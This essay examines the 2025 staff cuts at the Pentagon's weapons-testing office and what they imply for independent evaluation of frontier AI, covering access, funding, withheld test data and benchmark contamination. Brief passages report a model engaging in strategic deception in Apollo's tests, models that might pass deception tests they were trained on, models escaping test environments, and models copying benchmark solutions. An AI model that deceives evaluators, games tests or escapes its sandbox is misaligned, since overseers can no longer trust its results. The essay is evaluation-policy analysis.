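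DOT&E sent six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, until a temporary spending law halted layoffs across the government. By January 2026 it had 45 authorised civilian posts, according to figures GAO published in June 2026. Cyber testing had nine posts, one fewer than before the cuts, but land warfare had fallen from 19 to four and regained only one. DOT&E also closed two directorates, including one for emerging technologies.

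Losing senior staff affected DOT&E's standing as well as its workload. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped in arguments with the services. DOT&E replaced them with lower-grade staff who also kept their existing work assessing programs. The current director told GAO that he was trying to turn these positions into senior supervisory jobs, but they would still rank below the old deputy director posts.

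The end of contractor support had a more immediate effect. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, manages the Pentagon's central collection of raw test data under contract. GAO found that when work on the contract stopped, DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. Many of them were taking over programs from departed colleagues and needed the records more than usual. The director has a legal right to all the data, but this did not help much while the institute held it and had no contract to provide it. DOT&E also lost some of the secure rooms its staff need for classified work.

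GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository. The House's defence bill for 2027 has a section on such a repository, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

### Fewer programs under oversight

DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Some of the 92 programs no longer needed oversight because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. DOT&E decided that its oversight of others was no longer necessary, and it is harder to tell whether those decisions reflected sound judgement or a shortage of staff.

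DOT&E's staff shrank faster than its list of programs, so the number of programs per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 in 2024 (265 programs, 126 posts) to about 3.8 (173 programs, 45 posts). This ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because the posts include administrators and leave out military staff and contractors, but it agrees with what DOT&E's staff told GAO about having more programs to cover.

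Coverage is thinnest for programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a route that lets the services prototype and field equipment quickly by skipping many of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 such programs, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law lets the director designate any program as major for oversight, so DOT&E could oversee more of these programs, but it would have to find the staff to do so.

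These warnings come largely from people whose office had just lost most of its posts. They have an obvious interest in a larger office, but they also know best which reviews they no longer have time for. GAO concluded that the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults had increased, but it did not identify a case of this happening. Such a case could take years to appear, because troops may first discover an undocumented fault in combat.

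### The annual reports disappear from view

An earlier copy of DOT&E's website shows that it still listed a 2025 annual report after the staff cuts. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. The Pentagon described the removal as a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. POGO found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the department's website on 17 August, and it published its own copies.

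The security argument is weak for the old reports, because all of them were unclassified and some had been public for decades. It is stronger for future reports, because an enemy could learn from many separate unclassified descriptions of faults in current weapons.

Whether the removal was legal depends on which law applies. Warren and Norcross cite section 139, but it only requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version and does not mention a public website. Section 122a of Title 10, which POGO also cites, is a better basis for challenging the removal because it requires the Pentagon to make its mandatory reports to Congress available to the public.

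### Congress gives and takes away

Congress responded to the cuts in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also lets DOT&E hire federally funded research centres, such as the one that manages the test data, for work that includes planning tests and analysing results. The Secretary must make sure there is money for these contracts. The section also gives the director access to the services' approved test plans so that the director can review them independently.

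The same act weakened DOT&E's strongest power for a growing group of programs. Section 218, which appears in the notes of PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, created an alternative test pathway for programs that the Secretary designates and for new programs for software and certain related hardware. These programs do not need a test master plan or the initial operational test that normally comes before full production. DOT&E may not require a particular test plan from them or require advance approval of their tests.

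In return, DOT&E gets unrestricted access to all the raw test data from the programs it oversees, throughout their life. It must judge whether each program is collecting enough data, learning from it quickly enough, and becoming more effective, and summarise the results in its annual report to Congress. For software that changes every few weeks, this access could reveal more than a single large trial of a version that is soon replaced. But DOT&E must analyse the data continuously with far fewer analysts than before, and it can no longer hold back a test because the plan is poor.

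Much of the military's AI is software, so section 218 probably matters more for AI than the rules for tanks and aircraft do. For new AI programs on this pathway, DOT&E can still examine and report on the evidence but can no longer veto the test plan. By December 2028, the Secretary must report to Congress on how well the pathway works.

### The Pentagon's reasons and the critics' replies

In his order, Hegseth justified the cuts with estimated savings of $300 million a year and an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The cuts also fitted a broader policy. In November 2025, Hegseth said of the Pentagon's new buying system, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, waiting ten years for a well-tested weapon also endangers soldiers, because the old weapon they use in the meantime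 may be worse.

A service agency and DOT&E do duplicate work, since both analyse the same test. For a simple program with an honest service agency, the second analysis will usually confirm the first and add little. It is useful when the service has a strong interest in a good result, and because the service knows that someone outside will check, much as an audit rechecks a company's own accounts. GAO did find that the reorganisation had streamlined some of DOT&E's processes, so some of what was lost was not useful.

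Critics in Congress objected to the size of the cut and the lack of analysis behind it. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". Warren and Norcross asked which studies supported the cut and the estimated savings, and what part was played by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Congress also told DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. DOT&E had not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times.

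The savings look modest beside the cost of a failed weapon. The Pentagon spent six times as much developing the Army's IVAS goggles, which it will not field. The comparison is not entirely fair to Hegseth, because the Army had spent much of that money before DOT&E's main trial, and testing that late could save only what remained. Cutting the people who review tests will also do little to shorten delays if those delays come mostly from late discoveries and slow access to contractors' data, as GAO's work on test policy suggests.

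### A second understaffed office

The Pentagon's oversight of AI has also had staffing problems. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the department applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office handles this work and is supposed to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that, in February 2026, the program had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month.

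The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems they could have handled better together, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the findings. The council has resumed meeting but still lacks a charter. GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's roles and how often it meets, and deal with its shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations.

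This office promotes the adoption of AI as well as overseeing it, and unlike DOT&E, it is not an independent tester. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it from the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This resembles the arrangement before 1983, when the officials who reviewed operational tests worked for the under secretary who developed weapons.

### Which protections held

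Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop whatever the law did not require. The office itself survived because Congress had written it into law. For the same reason, it kept its power to approve test plans for ordinary major programs, and Congress must still have the director's report before full production. The senior deputies, the supporting contractors and much of the oversight list had no legal protection and were cut first.

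Writing a requirement into statute did not always protect it. Section 139 already entitled the director to "sufficient professional staff" when Hegseth cut the office by three quarters. Proving that 30 people are insufficient is harder than checking whether Congress has received a particular report. Section 904 strengthened the duty to provide money but again used the word "sufficient", without setting a minimum number of posts or a penalty. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, though it could keep an office large after its work had shrunk.

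Even a precise rule does more to ensure that the report is delivered than that the testing behind it is sound. A director with too few experts can still send Congress an opinion on time, and the law will allow production to proceed. But the report may contain less, because nobody had time to question the service's data or noticed that the trial omitted electronic jamming. GAO has expressed concern about gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which could lead to such omissions. Congress would find them hard to detect from the report alone.

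The statutes also did not protect DOT&E from Congress, which removed the office's veto over test plans for new software programs in the same act that tried to restore its resources. A future evaluator of AI models, public or private, would face similar pressure if its reviews seemed to delay products that officials wanted quickly. It would be in a stronger position than DOT&E was in 2025 if it kept its own copies of the test data, had a guaranteed minimum budget, and deposited its published reports with a third party.

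## Independent evaluators of frontier models: access and authority

Several organisations outside the AI companies test frontier models, but none has powers like DOT&E's. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain has the AI Security Institute, and private evaluators include METR and Apollo Research.

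### The American centre

CAISI works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The agreements allow classified testing, and experts from other agencies can take part. The stated aims include "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagrees with a finding can leave its model unchanged.

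A second federal arrangement overlaps with this one. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under the order, these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

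A thirty-day review may be too short for a model that worries its testers. The AI Security Institute's three rounds of testing, with quality checks and reporting, would take five to seven weeks if they ran one after another and the last took three weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists the length of the review as a possible gap, along with developers declining to take part and too narrow a definition of covered models. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might not be covered.

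The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Much weapons testing is secret too, but anyone can read the law that determines which programs need an operational test and what must happen before full production.

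CAISI, which receives $10 million annually, hired a director in April who lost the job within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The centre has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said that the White House had recently become involved in managing the centre, and that the centre's officials were now expected to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

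The centre has also stopped publishing its findings. Administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. On 30 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter questioning the White House about the pause, and in November the centre was still not publishing. DOT&E must send Congress an unclassified report each year, but CAISI's agreements with developers create no such duty. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). DOT&E's experience suggests that a specific duty to report would protect the centre's work better than a general statement of its purpose.

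### Britain's institute and the private evaluators

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 by ministerial decision, without a statute, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. The institute depends on developers for early access to models, but it chooses which risks to examine and considers this choice part of its independence. To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, the institute's staff may give the model extra training, connect it to software tools or break through its safeguards.

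In 2024 the institute published results for several large language models without naming them. This probably made developers more willing to cooperate, but a hospital or bank could not use the results to choose a product. The institute has since reported on some models by name.

METR is an American nonprofit known for measuring the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Donations fund it, and it has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. OpenAI gave it access to the o3 model about three weeks before release in April 2025. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI also gave METR background information and the model's reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes out before it answers. In exchange, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. If OpenAI had asked for changes, METR could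 have refused to publish the altered version, but it could not have published the original without permission.

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. Its funding has come from both grants and paid work. In 2025 it examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, because the model engaged in strategic deception too often. Anthropic published this advice in the system card, changed the model and released a later version. Apollo's warning may have contributed to the changes, although Anthropic had seen similar problems in its own tests. Anthropic alone judged whether the changes were enough.

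| | DOT&E and the services' agencies | CAISI | AI Security Institute | METR and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute for DOT&E | Executive decision and voluntary agreements | Ministerial decision and voluntary agreements | Private agreements |
| Funding | Congress, with each program paying for its tests | About $10 million a year from the government | About $80 million a year from the government | Donations and grants; Apollo also does paid work |
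| Access | All the Pentagon records that DOT&E's director considers necessary | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards | Unreleased models, by agreement | Varies by developer and model |
| Time | As long as the approved test plan takes | Varies; up to 30 days under the executive order | Days to several weeks | Often a few weeks |
| Publication | Unclassified annual report to Congress | No public reports since mid-2026 | Some results, within confidentiality limits | Some results, occasionally with the developer's approval |
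| Power to delay | Can withhold approval of a major program's test plan; full production waits for its report | None | None | None |

### What weapons testers can ask to see

For AI in weapons, the Department of Defense's rules give testers access to much more than the finished model. *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) makes the program manager responsible for giving the operational test agency the training data, the information attached to that data, and the model's technical specifications. The program manager must also work with the developer to provide the trained models and the legal right to use the data.

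Testers then help decide what goes into the contract. The manual lists access to each model's architecture, weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's performance claims. It also lists the developer's computing environment, the network that tracks versions, and the evidence that the hardware and software are safe.

Suppose a company sells the Army a system that recognises tanks in drone images. The training data might show that nearly all the pictures were taken in deserts, so testers would know to try forests and snow. With the trained parameters, they could run the system on their own computers as often as they liked. Records of the training method might show that the company trained twenty versions and reported only the best score. Version records would let testers confirm that the Army was receiving the version they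 had tested.

Testers get less access in practice than the rules suggest. The program manager must provide data and models, but testers can only help shape the contract terms for access to the development environment and training methods. Air Force testers told GAO that a contractor can charge more for this access or argue about it for months. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. It is therefore not yet a Pentagon standard for testing frontier models, but it shows what an evaluator of those models might reasonably ask for.

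Evaluators of frontier models generally get much less access than military testers. They mostly send requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers, and they rarely see the training data or a full account of the training. This is often enough to find out what a model can do, particularly if they can test it without its safeguards, but it is less suitable for finding out why a model behaves well. If a developer had trained its model on scenarios similar to Apollo's deception tests, the model might pass them and still deceive people in other situations. Apollo could suspect such training from the results, but could confirm or rule it out far more quickly with the training records.

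Copying the military rules in full would cause two problems. A frontier model learns from more text than any evaluator could read, so a tool for searching the data would be more useful than a copy. The model's parameters are also extremely valuable to thieves, and every copy is another target. Evaluators could avoid both problems by working on the developer's systems, as the manual's clause about the computing environment already suggests. They would then have to trust the developer's equipment and logs to some extent, so a few experiments on a copy in a secure government facility would be a sensible check.

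### The customer's leverage

The Pentagon can demand access because it is the customer. It can require access in the contract and refuse to buy if the company says no, and a company that builds tanks has few other buyers. A frontier developer sells to the public and does not need a tester's approval unless a law requires it. An individual subscriber has too little bargaining power to insist on seeing the training data.

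Governments buy frontier models too, which gives them some of the same leverage. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Those agencies could use their contracts to require better access for testers. Other customers would benefit only if the agencies published what they learned or the developer applied the resulting corrections to its public model. A developer with large commercial sales can also turn down a government contract more easily than a tank maker can.

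The US government has shown that it can stop a model by other means. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that it could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

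The directive came ten days after Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The two are legally compatible because the Commerce Department relied on its export powers, but developers could hardly have predicted the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it. Without published criteria, a developer cannot tell beforehand which test result would lead to a ban or what evidence would lift one. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. A weapons maker already has something close to this, since the test plan states the criteria before the trial starts.

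### Legal duties on outside evaluation

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. A company that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits.

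New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and reports rather than compulsory outside tests. A bipartisan House proposal to let federal law override state AI laws for three years could affect both state laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but developers may do this themselves. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, adds a commitment to bring in independent external evaluators. The code makes exceptions for a model that is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, and for a developer that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

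Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. In this respect it has more power than DOT&E, which cannot take a weapon out of service. But a developer can put a model on the European market without waiting for the Commission to test it.

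American federal policy still relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company agreed to work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls were effective (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Such an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own test procedure without running any tests on the model. The accord states that such steps might later become law. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

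### Proposals for an official evaluator

Some members of Congress want to replace these promises with requirements. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). They also wanted agencies to test more rigorously whether models can escape their isolated test environments. At least one bill in Congress would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

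*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, calls for a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. It says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. That is an exaggeration, given the work of CAISI and the British institute, but neither certifies that a model is safe.

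The second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), concerns the June executive order, under which the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. As a result, nobody outside can catch a mistake. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres as assessors and leave the final decision with the agencies. One candidate is the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages DOT&E's test data.

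These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, which partly answers the objection that too few people can do the work. But they may lack experience with frontier models. Drawing out the full abilities of a new model takes skill that developers pay very well for, and an official evaluator would have to compete with them to hire people who have it. An accrediting body could have to choose between approving weak evaluators and making every developer wait for the few good ones.

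The centres' rules on outside work keep them from depending on developers' money, but they depend on the government. Several already work for the agencies whose judgements they would be checking. The government can also stop their contracts, as it did with the institute's in 2025. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that neither developers nor the agencies controlled, would reduce both kinds of pressure. Congress would have to fix the levy in law, or the evaluator would have to ask for it again every year.

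Protecting confidential information is difficult even when the evaluator is honest. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Companies also worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets and later work for a competitor. Both risks depend on how much information leaves the company, which is another reason to do most testing on its premises.

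Adding an assessor also takes time. The federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts. A month's delay matters little for a weapon that takes 12 years to deliver, but a developer could lose much of its lead over a competitor that releases a model every few months. A law could let the developer release the model if the evaluator missed a deadline. The time allowed would have to be counted from when the evaluator had working access, since a developer could otherwise hand over the model late and wait for the deadline to pass.

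An evaluator modelled on DOT&E would have less power than a licensing body, because once it had reported, a developer could release the model whatever the report said. Congress can withhold money from a weapon that did poorly, but a poor report on a commercial model would have to influence customers, insurers or courts instead, and they would need to be able to read it. A right to publish is therefore even more important for an evaluator of AI models than for DOT&E.

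### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even a well-funded evaluator needs a standard to test against, and developers currently write most of the thresholds in their safety frameworks. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this weakens standards that nuclear and defence engineers established long ago. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. Starr believed that technical experts should estimate how likely and how bad a harm would be, while a democratic society should decide how much of it to tolerate. He proposed, for example, that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, which was about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. On this view, an AI company that sets the limit for a risk it measures is making a decision that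 belongs to society.

Khlaaf and West also object that the companies' limits are vague. Engineers grade safety systems by how often they may fail when needed. An emergency shutdown may fail at most once in 10,000 times at the strictest level and once in ten at the loosest. A commitment that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" contains no such number and doesn't define a catastrophe.

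Another complaint is about how AI companies use the term "safety case". Engineers traditionally use it for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have applied it to general-purpose models that have no particular use. Khlaaf and West fear that a defence official who recognises the term will approve a system on much weaker evidence than the term normally implies.

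Defenders of the companies' thresholds can reply that the thresholds mostly address a different question, whether a model would give a malicious person a dangerous new ability. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of thousands of valves, but nobody has such records for novel attacks by people who change their methods when one fails. A figure like one in 10,000 would therefore be mostly guesswork. The AI Security Institute instead looks to threat modelling to identify which abilities should count as thresholds. The Pentagon has also left generative AI out of its own manual on AI testing, so the companies had no detailed military standard to weaken.

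This reply works better for public releases than for weapons. The military's general safety standards still apply to a weapon that contains a frontier model, and a company's thresholds do not replace them. Evidence that a model gives little help with biological weapons does not show how often it would mistake an ambulance for an army truck.

Khlaaf and West describe the companies' concerns about dangerous capabilities as speculative, but that description no longer holds for hacking. The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after concerns arose about the models' security capabilities.

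Their argument about who should decide does not depend on that point, and evaluators partly agree with it. The AI Security Institute thinks governments have a significant role in setting thresholds, as 27 countries and the EU recognised at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The American executive order moves the decision on one threshold from the companies to the NSA, which makes it in secret. Khlaaf and West had warned that military classification would add to the companies' own secrecy. Congress could avoid some of that secrecy by debating and publishing the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without expert help, and letting the NSA classify only the test problems.

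## Withheld test data and the statistics of test design

Test problems can be worth keeping secret even when they reveal nothing dangerous. A model that has seen a problem and its solution may pass by remembering them, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems. The Department of Defense's manual on AI testing guards against this by dividing a program's data into four sets and withholding one from the developer.

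### The four datasets

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Developer and testers | |
| Validation | The developer uses it to check learning and adjust settings | Developer and testers | Comes from the same population |
| Test | Both sides measure the finished model with it | Developer and testers | May come from the same population |
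| Independent test | Testers judge performance in operational conditions | Testers and a "trusted agent" | Has no items in common, and includes new kinds of cases |

Suppose again that a company is selling the Army a system that recognises tanks in drone images. The company trains the model on the first set and uses the validation set to choose settings, such as how much the model adjusts after each batch of examples. Because the company keeps the settings that score best, the model's validation score overstates its performance. The test set is used after training to measure performance more fairly, and sharing it lets the company and the Army check that they are evaluating the model in the same way.

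A shared test set gradually loses its value, however. Suppose the company trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them all on the same 400 test images. Each score has a standard error of two percentage points. If chance affects the versions independently, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average, and the company may honestly believe it has found a better model.

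The independent test set prevents this because the company never sees it. It has to represent real operations, using existing scenarios such as those for defence planning. It also has to allow for erroneous inputs and include cases unlike the training data. For the tank system, that could mean snow, half-hidden vehicles and pictures from a muddy lens. The images may be real or synthetic.

The program manager and the test organisations jointly appoint the trusted agent. The agent helps build and maintain the test data, and works with the operational test agency to select the independent set and keep it in reserve. The manual does not define a trusted agent or set out who qualifies. This is a weakness because the program manager wants the system to pass. An organisation with no stake in the result would be a sensible choice.

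Under the manual, testing may also include adding to the independent set over time, and the program should describe these additions in its requirements and test plans. The first version might contain only a dozen night-time images, too few to support a conclusion about night operations. The Army may also later send the drones somewhere nobody considered at the start. Repeated use of the set is another reason to add items, because even a company that learns only its score can submit many versions and keep the one that scores best by chance.

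### Benchmarks that leak into training

Frontier developers train their models on much of the public internet, where many benchmarks are published. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. In each of its 500 tasks, a model receives a real bug report from an open-source project and passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models had already seen the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task, varying its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

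Some of the hidden tests were unfair, so remembering a task can help even a very capable programmer. One task required the fix to include a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software's developers had added this setting in a later version. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that scored well above 84% might therefore have memorized some of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

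### What private test sets achieve

SWE-Bench Pro is meant to limit leaks in two ways. Its 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences might discourage developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of start-up companies, and 858 more are held in reserve. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. By autumn 2026, the leading model on the private set scored 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private one, according to Morph, a vendor that republishes Scale's figures.

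GPT-5's drop is too large to be chance if the tasks are independent, though the drop for Opus 4.1 could be. These gaps may reflect how much the models remembered, but commercial code may also be harder to work on. The reserve tasks would make a fairer comparison because they come from public projects much like those in the public set. They could show whether developers had tuned their models to the published tasks, but not whether a model remembered code that was on the internet all along.

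Keeping test data private also doesn't fix a bad test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A model that can look up an answer during the test doesn't need to have memorized it.

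Another difficulty is deciding who should hold the secret data. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI produced with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but about 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on the material, according to a statement from Epoch AI in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI was both the developer and the trusted agent for most of the test data.

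Epoch AI could check for a leak by comparing how OpenAI's models did on the problems it held back and on those OpenAI could see. In Tier 4, the hardest group, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those (18%) and ten of the other 20 (50%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A leak would produce the opposite pattern. Its successor, GPT-5.4 Pro, also did worse on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of the rest, as a leak might cause. Neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The comparisons therefore gave no good evidence of a leak, but Epoch AI held back too few problems to rule out a modest one.

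GPT-5.4 Pro also solved one problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Keeping a question secret is not enough if part of the answer is already public. Secrecy also means that few outsiders can check the questions for mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An independent test set needs its own reviewers, who must be as reliable as the trusted agent.

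Defence researchers have reached similar conclusions about language models. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024), a report for DOT&E, recommended a private dataset for each task that the Pentagon wants a model to do, because public datasets will probably end up in training data. In July 2026, NIST announced a similar civilian program that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Outside experts can contribute datasets, and NIST reports how leading models perform on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

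Running such a test can leak the data. Military testers can run a trained model on their own computers, but an evaluator of a frontier model usually sends each question to the developer's servers. The developer then has the questions, though not the answers, unless it has agreed not to record them. An evaluator without such an agreement should treat questions as partly compromised after one use and replace them regularly. The Pentagon's idea of a growing dataset is therefore even more useful for frontier models than for weapons.

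### Choosing what to vary

A secret dataset can still be a poor test if all its items are alike. Defence testers avoid this with designed experiments, in which they decide beforehand which conditions to change and in what combinations. A condition that may affect the result is called a factor, and the values it is given are its levels. For a vehicle, temperature might be a factor, with arctic, mild and desert levels.

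It is less obvious what the factors are for a language model. O’Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, made a first attempt at a list, drawing on experience as a chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center. The examples concern systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. Suppose the Army wants such an assistant for its supply officers. O'Brien's categories could lead to these ten factors, with three levels each:

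| Source of variation | Factors and levels |
|---|---|
| Users | Expertise (novice, mid-career, advanced); time available (short, normal, ample) |
| Questions | Typing errors (none, one, several); jargon (none, common, local); assumptions (correct, partly wrong, wrong) |
| Documents | Text quality (digital, good scan, poor scan); age (current, mixed, obsolete); tables (none, simple, complex) |
| Answers | Documents needed (one, two, more); answer present (fully, partly, not at all) |

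Some of these factors reflect how developers train language models. Training on human approval can make a model too agreeable, so O'Brien recommends questions that contain a mistake and require the model to contradict the user. Other questions should have no answer in the documents, so that "I don't know" is the right reply. A tester can also respond to a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and see whether the model abandons it.

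Ten factors at three levels give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At ten minutes each, one officer would need almost five years of full-time work to try them all. A common shortcut is to start from normal conditions and change one factor at a time. That takes only 21 trials, but it never combines two unusual conditions. The assistant might handle poor scans and complex tables separately but fail on a poor scan of a complex table.

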